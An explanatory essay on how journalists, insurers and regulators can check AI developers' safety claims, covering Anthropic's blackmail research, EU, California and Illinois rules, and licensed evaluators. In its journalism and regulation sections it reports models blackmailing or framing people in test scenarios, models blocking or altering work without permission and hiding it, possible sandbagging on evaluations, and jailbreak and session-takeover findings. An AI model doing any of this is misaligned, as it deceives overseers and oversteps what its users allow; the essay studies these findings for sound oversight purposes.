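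AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors regularly but can lose them their money if a defined disaster occurs. Investors put up the money in advance, so it is available when needed, but only up to the value of the bonds. The contract must also define an AI disaster precisely enough to settle whether one has happened. Trout (2024) instead proposes that developers above a computing threshold pay a compulsory fee for each training run. A fee based on computing power would be easy to calculate, but careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large runs.

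Weil accepts that private insurance cannot handle the most extreme risks alone and wants governments to keep watching the dangers that premiums do not reflect. He argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment during tests, would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is probably true of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it is less clear for a model that behaves well for years and then causes a disaster, because the insurer would have had no earlier claims to learn from.

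## How should journalists report a developer's safety claim?

Most people will learn the result of any check on a developer's safety claims from the news. Reporters often have only a few hours and a company announcement sent under embargo, on condition that nobody publishes it before a set time. Few outside experts have seen the evidence by then. Those who have may need the company's goodwill to see more, and confidentiality agreements stop many employees from talking. Reporters also depend on the company, because if it stops briefing them, they will get the next announcement later than their competitors.

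An embargo can improve a story if it gives the reporter time to read the technical document and show it to an outside expert. Some embargoes forbid sharing the document, but a reporter can ask the company for permission and, if it refuses, say so in the story.

### How claims grow between the paper and the news

The best evidence on how scientific claims become inflated comes from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its journal article and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

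| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes inferred from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Exaggerating also brought the universities little extra coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice led to news coverage 59% of the time, compared with 52% for other releases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

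These figures can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an exciting finding may tempt both press officers and reporters to overstate it. *Claims of causality in health news* (2019) describes an experiment that tested this. Researchers worked with nine British press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to different edits. Some edits matched the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, and others added a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

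News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested the first kind of edit, compared with 52% when they had not. The main claims in the stories did not improve reliably. But press offices could reject the edits, and many releases in the comparison group were already cautious, so the experiment probably understated the effect of careful wording. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release's headline did, and 32% if it did not. This larger gap is weaker evidence because the press offices' own choices contributed to it. The suggested edits did not detectably reduce coverage, as 55% of releases got coverage with or without them.

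Caveats in press releases reach the news more often than press officers might expect. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added 534 releases from leading journals to the earlier set. Only about one release in seven included a caveat about its advice or causal claims. The odds that a news story would include a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one, and releases with caveats were not reliably less likely to get coverage.

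Checking a claim against the research is harder for reporters covering AI than for health reporters. Sumner's team could compare each health press release with a peer-reviewed article, but AI developers often publish their research on their own websites, alongside a shorter version for the public. The comparison also took the team three to four hours for each set of article, release and news stories, which may be all the time a reporter has.

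Company announcements have also long shaped much of the news about AI. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI in the first eight months of 2018 centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Coverage has changed a lot since then, so the figure is a poor guide to coverage today.

According to Science Media Centre NZ's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre proposed that journals treat press releases as part of the scientific publication, hold authors to account for exaggerated claims and publish criticism of the releases. This approach would suit AI well. A developer could name a researcher who is accountable for each headline figure and link the figure to the experiment that produced it.

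### One claim, six questions

Anthropic's blackmail research is good practice for reporters because the company published both a technical post and a shorter public one about it. In the technical post, Kutasov and colleagues report that training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to zero on one test. A reporter could ask which models they trained, whose test it was, what they compared the result with, what happened on other tests, who could repeat the work and who gains from it.

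This result came from Claude Sonnet 4, which was already a year old. Anthropic has since used the techniques on every commercial model from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow. A headline about "Claude" would therefore suggest more than the experiment showed.

Anthropic also wrote the test. The score is an average over three fictional situations, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The company deliberately made the original scenarios extreme. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the scenarios left models no other way to achieve their goals, and models preferred ethical options when they had them. Neither the 22% failure rate before training nor the much lower rate afterwards estimates how often Claude misbehaves at work.

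Finding the right comparison takes more care, because the two posts contain several pairs of before-and-after figures.

| Before | After | What differs between the two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 96% (blackmail) | 0% | Opus 4 compared with every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, after many changes to training |
| 65% (blackmail) | 19% | Experimental models without and with training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI |
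| 22% (average of three scenarios) | About 1% | Sonnet 4 before and after training on ethical advice |

A reporter in a hurry could easily combine the method in the last row with the numbers in the first, and write that lessons in ethical advice cut blackmail from 96% to zero. The health researchers' distinction between experiments and correlations can help reporters choose the right verb. Kutasov and colleagues changed Sonnet 4's training and measured the result, so "cut" is fair for the drop from 22%. The commercial models in the first row differ in many ways, so it is safer to write that their blackmail rate "fell".

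The zero in the introduction to the technical post is a slight exaggeration, because figures further down imply a rate of about 1%. The difference is tiny, and a test like this could hardly detect it, but "zero" sounds as if the problem has been solved.

The description of the method can also mislead. As the last step in preparing the training data, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the company's written principles. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than the original 22%. Practice at giving advice did little by itself, and nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers the model learned from.

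Anthropic dates its run of perfect scores from Haiku 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas resembling the test. The main text of its public post mentions such training only for another model, Sonnet 4.5, so a reporter who read only the post would probably not realise that the first model with a perfect score had also received it. The post does warn that training of this kind may not carry over to other situations.

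### What happened on other tests

Among the versions Anthropic compared, the advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to pass one test. But Anthropic also wrote that assessment, and used an older version of it.

Later models with perfect scores on the blackmail test have behaved less well in other tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models from several developers in a simulated AI company and had them work on an experiment that the models had objected to. None of the five Claude models secretly sabotaged it in 20 runs each. But Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, and told the team it had done so. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

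A headline that Claude defies its users two times out of three would be as misleading as one that it never misbehaves. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures, and they warn that the failure rates they found can't be used to rank the models. Twenty attempts is also so few that, by their method of calculating uncertainty, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 16%.

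In December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote "often", so the advice training may be an exception. He was also explaining why Anthropic needs his team's research, which gives him a reason to stress the limits of other methods. But his remark doesn't help the company sell Claude, and a story that quoted the May result without it would now be incomplete.

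### The sentence to print

Outsiders could try the method on an open model, though not on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues describe the steps but warn that undocumented details may matter. They also call replication by other laboratories essential. A reporter could ask Anthropic whether anyone has tried to replicate the work, and whether it will release the training data.

Anthropic gains if customers and investors believe the result. That is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, but the researchers' openness about the weakness of training on lookalike dilemmas counts in their favour. A careful reporter could print this:

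> Anthropic says that training an older AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, on carefully written ethical advice cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. The result comes from the company's own tests, which used fictional scenarios, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude without Anthropic's help.

The next sentence could add that the model also improved on a broader Anthropic test, and that another team at the company has since written that such training often carries over poorly. A short, accurate headline would be "Anthropic says ethics training improved older AI model in its own tests."

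Journalists can err by repeating the claim without its limits, as The Next Web did with the blackmail score, or by dismissing the result because the company evaluated its own work. Readers of a dismissive story would not learn that 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely helped, or that better explanations helped a great deal. Both findings are useful to anyone trying to make AI safer, including Anthropic's competitors.

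### Whom to quote

Reporters often balance a company's claim by quoting a critic, but a critic who hasn't read the research adds little. If a Claude researcher describes an experiment and a well-known sceptic replies that AI companies can't be trusted, readers may think experts disagree about the experiment when only one of them has discussed it. An academic who has trained open models in a similar way and can say whether 22% was a fair starting point would be a better choice. If no such person is available before the deadline, the reporter can say so instead of quoting a general complaint.

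The right expert also depends on the question. Anthropic's researchers know more than almost anyone about how their training changed Sonnet 4, but they have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept. A critic who could not train a model may have a good argument about that.

NPR's report on OpenAI's embedded evaluators is a good example. It compared the evaluators' terms with the chief executive's earlier promise, quoted a critic with specific objections to those terms, and printed OpenAI's reply. Readers could see what the two sides disagreed about and check most of it against published documents.

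Journalists should also describe outside evaluators accurately. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the story's main finding to "an independent monitoring group". The group was METR, which depended on Anthropic for access and let the company redact its report. "METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to examine its research" is only a few words longer and gives readers a better idea of where the finding came from.

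### The newsroom's own ties

Many news organisations have financial ties to the companies they cover. The Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023. The Financial Times, The Atlantic, Vox Media and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed agreements with OpenAI in 2024. News Corp's deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times has the opposite conflict, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI.

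Publishers reply that their business departments make these deals and that reporters and editors stay independent. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI, a business partner, had dismissed three safety researchers. That supports the publishers' claim, but only modestly, because outsiders can't count the stories that editors decided not to pursue.

Donors worried about AI risk also pay for some reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds journalists to work in established newsrooms, and its supporters have included Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. A sceptic might expect these reporters to exaggerate the danger, or to be gentle with Anthropic because of the donors' investments in it. Tarbell says its funders have no control over what its journalists write, and the host newsroom edits their work, which is a real safeguard. But a donor can still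 influence coverage by paying for more reporters on one subject than another.

Vox has told readers of its AI coverage about its parent company's agreement with OpenAI, and that a foundation run by an early Anthropic investor helps fund its Future Perfect section. It says its reporting remains editorially independent. Disclosures like these are most useful when they appear in the story itself and name the company, because few readers will look for a general page about funding.

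A newsroom can reassign a story if the reporter owns shares in the developer, but changing reporters doesn't remove the conflict when the whole organisation has a contract with the developer. The newsroom can still let readers check its work by linking to the technical document as well as the announcement, and by publishing the questions the company declined to answer.

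## What can regulators do when developers know more than they do?

A government can compel a company to hand over documents that a reporter can only request. But its officials still need to know which documents to ask for and whether the answers make sense. Many of the people who could tell them work for developers, so a regulator without that expertise has to get it from the companies it regulates.

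### How regulators borrow expertise

The simplest option for regulators is to consult the companies. SB 813, a California law of September 2026 on private bodies that check AI systems, requires this. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state agency in charge must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Inviting competitors makes sense because an engineer from one company can tell when another company exaggerates the difficulty of a test. But competitors are less likely to disagree about a rule that would cost all of them money.

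A company can also lend the regulator an employee for a fixed period, which is called secondment. Seconded engineers know the current methods, but they expect to return to an employer that may remember how they behaved. Regulators can avoid this problem by hiring engineers outright, though those engineers may still have friends in the industry or hope to return to it. Britain's AISI recruited some of its senior researchers this way, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

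Even people who want strict independence rules find it hard to do without industry staff. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on draft EU rules for the experts who will examine AI models for the European Commission. He notes that the EU's medicines agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years. But he proposed that until August 2028 AI experts could come straight from developers, because so few other people are qualified. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. In both periods, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a developer.

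The final rules are looser. The Commission must consider an expert's ties over at least the previous 12 months, but no particular tie automatically disqualifies anyone. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss them if their independence comes into serious doubt. The rules on experts don't require them to wait before taking a job with a developer.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Money and future jobs are the familiar causes, but relying on the industry for information can have the same effect. Officials who learn about AI mainly from developers will learn which dangers developers measure, how they measure them and which objections they consider naive. The officials may then base rules on those dangers and tests, sincerely believing that no better basis is available.

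Kalkar and colleagues worry about this kind of capture. They note that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional and social networks and think about AI risk in similar ways. They also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". A rule about shareholdings would not prevent that.

Some critics see the focus on catastrophes as a sign that regulators and developers share an outlook. Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the US government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses nearly the same figures in its law. The similarity doesn't show who influenced whom, since a company may copy a number that legislators have already chosen. But even an independent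 regulator will learn little about fraud or dangerous medical advice if it looks only for disasters of this size.

Bommasani and colleagues draw on cases from consumer products and energy to recommend that governments "trust but verify", using the industry's expertise while building independent ways to check its claims. To avoid sharing the industry's outlook, a regulator would also need advice from people who think differently, such as hospital safety officers or security staff at companies that AI agents have attacked.

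### Who has to prove what

A regulator that knows less than the developer can require the developer to show that its model is safe enough. The developer then has a reason to fill gaps in the regulator's knowledge. If the regulator instead has to show that a model is dangerous before it can act, any gap in its knowledge helps the developer.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that of 100 models, tests show 30 to be safe and 10 to be dangerous, and are inconclusive for the other 60. Companies can release 90 of the models if the government must prove danger, but only 30 if they must prove safety themselves, so the burden of proof decides more cases than the tests do.

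A developer can meet that burden only if somebody has defined what counts as proof. Without that definition, officials might accept any well-written argument, or reject everything to protect themselves from blame. They also need staff who can find weaknesses in a long technical case, and the political support to delay a popular product. Drug regulators took decades to acquire all of this.

Demanding raw results places less of a burden on the developer. A regulator with the transcripts and scoring rules can reach its own conclusions, as the FDA does with patient data. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they run to comply with it, including the results, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also record their key decisions about risk. These records could provide the complete list of tests that outsiders lack,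 though a developer might not count an abandoned pilot as an evaluation run to comply with the Code. The AI Office would have to ask for pilots explicitly and employ people who can rescore transcripts.

A regulator can also require a written response to every significant finding. This needs less technical skill, because an official can see whether a company has answered and met the deadline. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document what it fixed or why it disagrees, and that the evaluator then repeat the relevant tests and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Unresolved disputes would stay on the record. Companies seldom publicly document a response now, so this may be the easiest improvement available.

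### The law in December 2026

Most existing laws leave the choice of checker to the developer.

| Law or framework | Is outside evaluation required? | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | The developer | Not specified, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer financially | A summary of the developer's own report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
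| EU Commission evaluations | When the Commission orders one | The Commission | The Commission, when it hires experts | No duty to publish results in the rules on evaluations |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified | Summaries of risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever wants an assessment | The company under assessment may pay | The state's criteria for checkers |
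| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit |
| US voluntary framework | No | The government does the testing | Not disclosed | Very little so far |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators should get enough time, and 20 business days is suitable for most tests under the Code. They should also have access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission.

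The Code's first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer makes this comparison itself, partly by showing that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. The developer therefore has another reason not to try hard for high scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But an evaluator who needs confidential information counts as qualified only after agreeing to protect it. A developer that demanded unreasonable secrecy might therefore find no qualified evaluators and still claim the exception, unless the AI Office examined the developer's terms.

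Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out, but the Commission's powers apply to every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU. Providers that refuse a request for access face fines, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission can use these powers when it lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk.

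Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see which tests the Commission is running. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

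Uuk gives a good example of why such access is useful. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have performed badly on purpose without METR noticing. METR could only report that limitation. The Commission could demand the access needed to investigate it, but would still need enough people who knew what to look for.

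Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers of the largest models must hire an auditor each year from 2028 if their revenue is above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read this material on site and take no notes.

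The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, while one that promised more could fail. The auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but the audit is not designed to assess whether those tests were good.

The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows. The state also receives a redacted copy. If the state obtains an unredacted copy, the law protects it from freedom-of-information requests, but the state has no express right to demand one. A regulator that sees only what the public sees can't tell whether the company has redacted too much.

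A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more than the fine.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and report the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A company that used none can comply by saying so. Developers also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the legislature amended the bill to keep those summaries from the public.

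No US federal law requires outside evaluation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system works more like licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government therefore has real power over releases, but the public can't see what it tests or how it decides.

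Members of Congress have proposed having licensed private bodies check developers. Under a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, these bodies would be licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and would audit developers twice a year. The draft would also protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the pressures that seem to keep financial auditors careful. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, also provided for assessments every six months by licensed private bodies.

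Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised version of that bill with two others. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts more of the burden of proof on them. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so developers would no longer choose who checks them. None of the three had become law by early December.

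### What public laboratories can test

AISI and the Commerce Department's CAISI both employ researchers who test models themselves. They can test an open model without anyone's permission. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI ran models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own servers. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

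Any well-equipped laboratory could repeat most of that work, which makes the result easier to trust. But a government can have a conflict of interest too. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so it had reason to welcome a report that made a Chinese rival look unsafe. Publishing the methods is as useful a safeguard against a government's conflict of interest as it is against a developer's.

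Public laboratories can also test closed products through an ordinary account, but for deeper tests they have mostly relied on the company's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two examples. CAISI found a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. AISI looked for ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. For this work, OpenAI gave it, among other things, details of unfinished safeguards and a version of the model without the usual refusals. Outsiders could not have obtained these, and OpenAI wrote the published account of the work.

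Britain set up AISI in 2023 without any legal power to demand access to models. It has depended on companies for early access, versions without safeguards, and information about how they trained and use their models. A company that disliked AISI's findings could cooperate less next time, so AISI, though a public body, has some of the same reasons for tact that METR has described.

To work well, a public laboratory needs a legal right of access, salaries that can attract specialists, enough computing power to run long tests, and systems secure enough that a company can't refuse access on security grounds. The European Commission has the legal right, while Britain and the United States have had more practice at testing. It isn't clear that any government has all four.

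### Licensing private checkers

Governments that can't hire enough specialists can license private ones. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. The licence is supposed to assure customers and courts that the checker is competent, even if they can't judge its work themselves.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. Companies don't have to use one, but those that do may pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its assessments. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public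 register of AI auditors. Connecticut is trying out the idea with up to five organisations, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether it needs them.

A licensing body has to tell good work from bad, which is hard when developers know more than it does. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, where supervisors slip test cases into routine work without telling the staff. A licensing body could similarly give evaluators a model with a planted fault. If an evaluator passed the model, the body would have evidence of a weakness that a list of qualifications could not reveal.

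The plan also needs enough organisations to license. Illinois's audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If too few auditors are ready, the state may have to accept weak ones or leave the requirement unenforced.

Developers generally say they support outside assessment. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wants the terms to be flexible. A good argument for this is that leading companies release a new model about every two months, and a law that named particular tests could force everyone to keep running them after they had stopped being useful. Illinois avoids this by requiring auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but such standards barely exist yet for AI safety.

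Flexibility can become a problem when it extends beyond the choice of test. A developer might also want to decide which evaluator to use, what the evaluator may see and when it may publish. A law could let evaluators change their methods as the science improves while guaranteeing their right to information and to report unfavourable results. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators would write down in advance what evidence they needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. If the company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass the evaluation by hiding evidence.

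Kalkar and colleagues support licensed verification in principle but fear that it will be too narrow and that developers will capture it. Of the eight American laws and bills they list, the three that provide for regular audits of leading developers all concentrate on models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to also examine how hospitals, schools and employers use AI, because a model that is harmless for drafting emails could do harm when used to screen job applicants.

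Ordinary harms already have regulators. Employment agencies can investigate unfair hiring, and courts can compensate people for defective products. Nobody can adequately compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so it makes sense to assign scarce specialists to catastrophic risks first. That doesn't justify permanently excluding ordinary harms from the system, since a hiring regulator may also need facts about the model that only the developer has.

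The charge of capture is harder to answer, because a licence alone does little to change who evaluators know, who pays them or how they think. Preventing whoever pays for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator would help reduce the financial conflict. To counter evaluators' shared outlook, a licensing body could require teams to include people from outside the small community of AI safety specialists, and ask two organisations with different views to examine the same claim.

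### Protecting employees and punishing false statements

Employees can tell a regulator about problems it would not have thought to ask about. They need protection from dismissal and a safe way to report to someone who understands what they are saying. Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates.

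The Illinois protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new law also lists who may receive employees' reports, chiefly state and federal authorities and certain colleagues. Outside evaluators aren't on the list, so the law might not help a researcher in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR. In California, amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its protections, according to a state legislative analysis, although contractors may see the same evidence as staff.

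A ban on false statements makes a developer's word more reliable, because lying becomes more expensive. California and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Amendments to that law also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

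These bans work best on definite claims. If a company reported a test it had not run, its records could prove the lie. A claim that the remaining risk is "low" would be much harder to prosecute, because the company could point to honest experts who agreed. Carefully worded statements such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to prosecute, since the words were true and the figure was uncertain. Regulators could make the bans more useful by requiring companies to state specific facts, such as how many tests they ran and which version of the model they tested.

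One objection, from a comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that companies may respond by talking less about catastrophic risk. A lawyer could well advise a chief executive to stop giving frank interviews, and the public would lose some useful admissions. But the laws require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't stay completely silent. The good-faith exception protects developers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives careless ones an argument to make in court.

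### Can evaluation create false comfort?

Some critics think that evaluations could make people less safe by persuading them that somebody has dealt with the danger. A pass usually means that a particular version met particular criteria, but customers may take it to mean that the company's AI is safe. Evaluators who see only what the developer shows them are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", according to a description quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. Legislators who trust a pass may also see less need for stronger rules.

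CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under an earlier version of the bill, a developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if a private body had certified the model. Victims would have had to rebut that presumption, even though the developer might have chosen the certifier. The legislature dropped this provision. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it, and the state must announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

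The harm from false comfort depends on how people react when a model passes an evaluation. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and that an evaluation catches six of them, so companies release four dangerous models instead of 10. The evaluation makes things worse only if misplaced trust causes each of those four to do more than 2.5 times as much damage as it otherwise would have (10 divided by 4). This could happen if, for instance, a power company let a certified model control equipment that it would never have entrusted to an uncertified one.

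If the evaluation caught only one of the 10, nine would get through, and an increase of about 11% in damage would cancel the benefit. Weak evaluations are therefore the most likely to do harm, so a government shouldn't attach large rewards to passing them. It could first use an evaluation just to gather information, and make approvals depend on it only after tests with planted faults had shown how many dangerous models it misses.

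Evaluators can reduce false comfort by stating which version they tested, what they could not examine and when the result expires. Kalkar and colleagues want every public statement to include the evaluation's limits, and want a changed model to be reassessed. Some readers will ignore these details, but without any evaluation, the developer's own reassurance would often be the only one available, and people can trust that too much as well.
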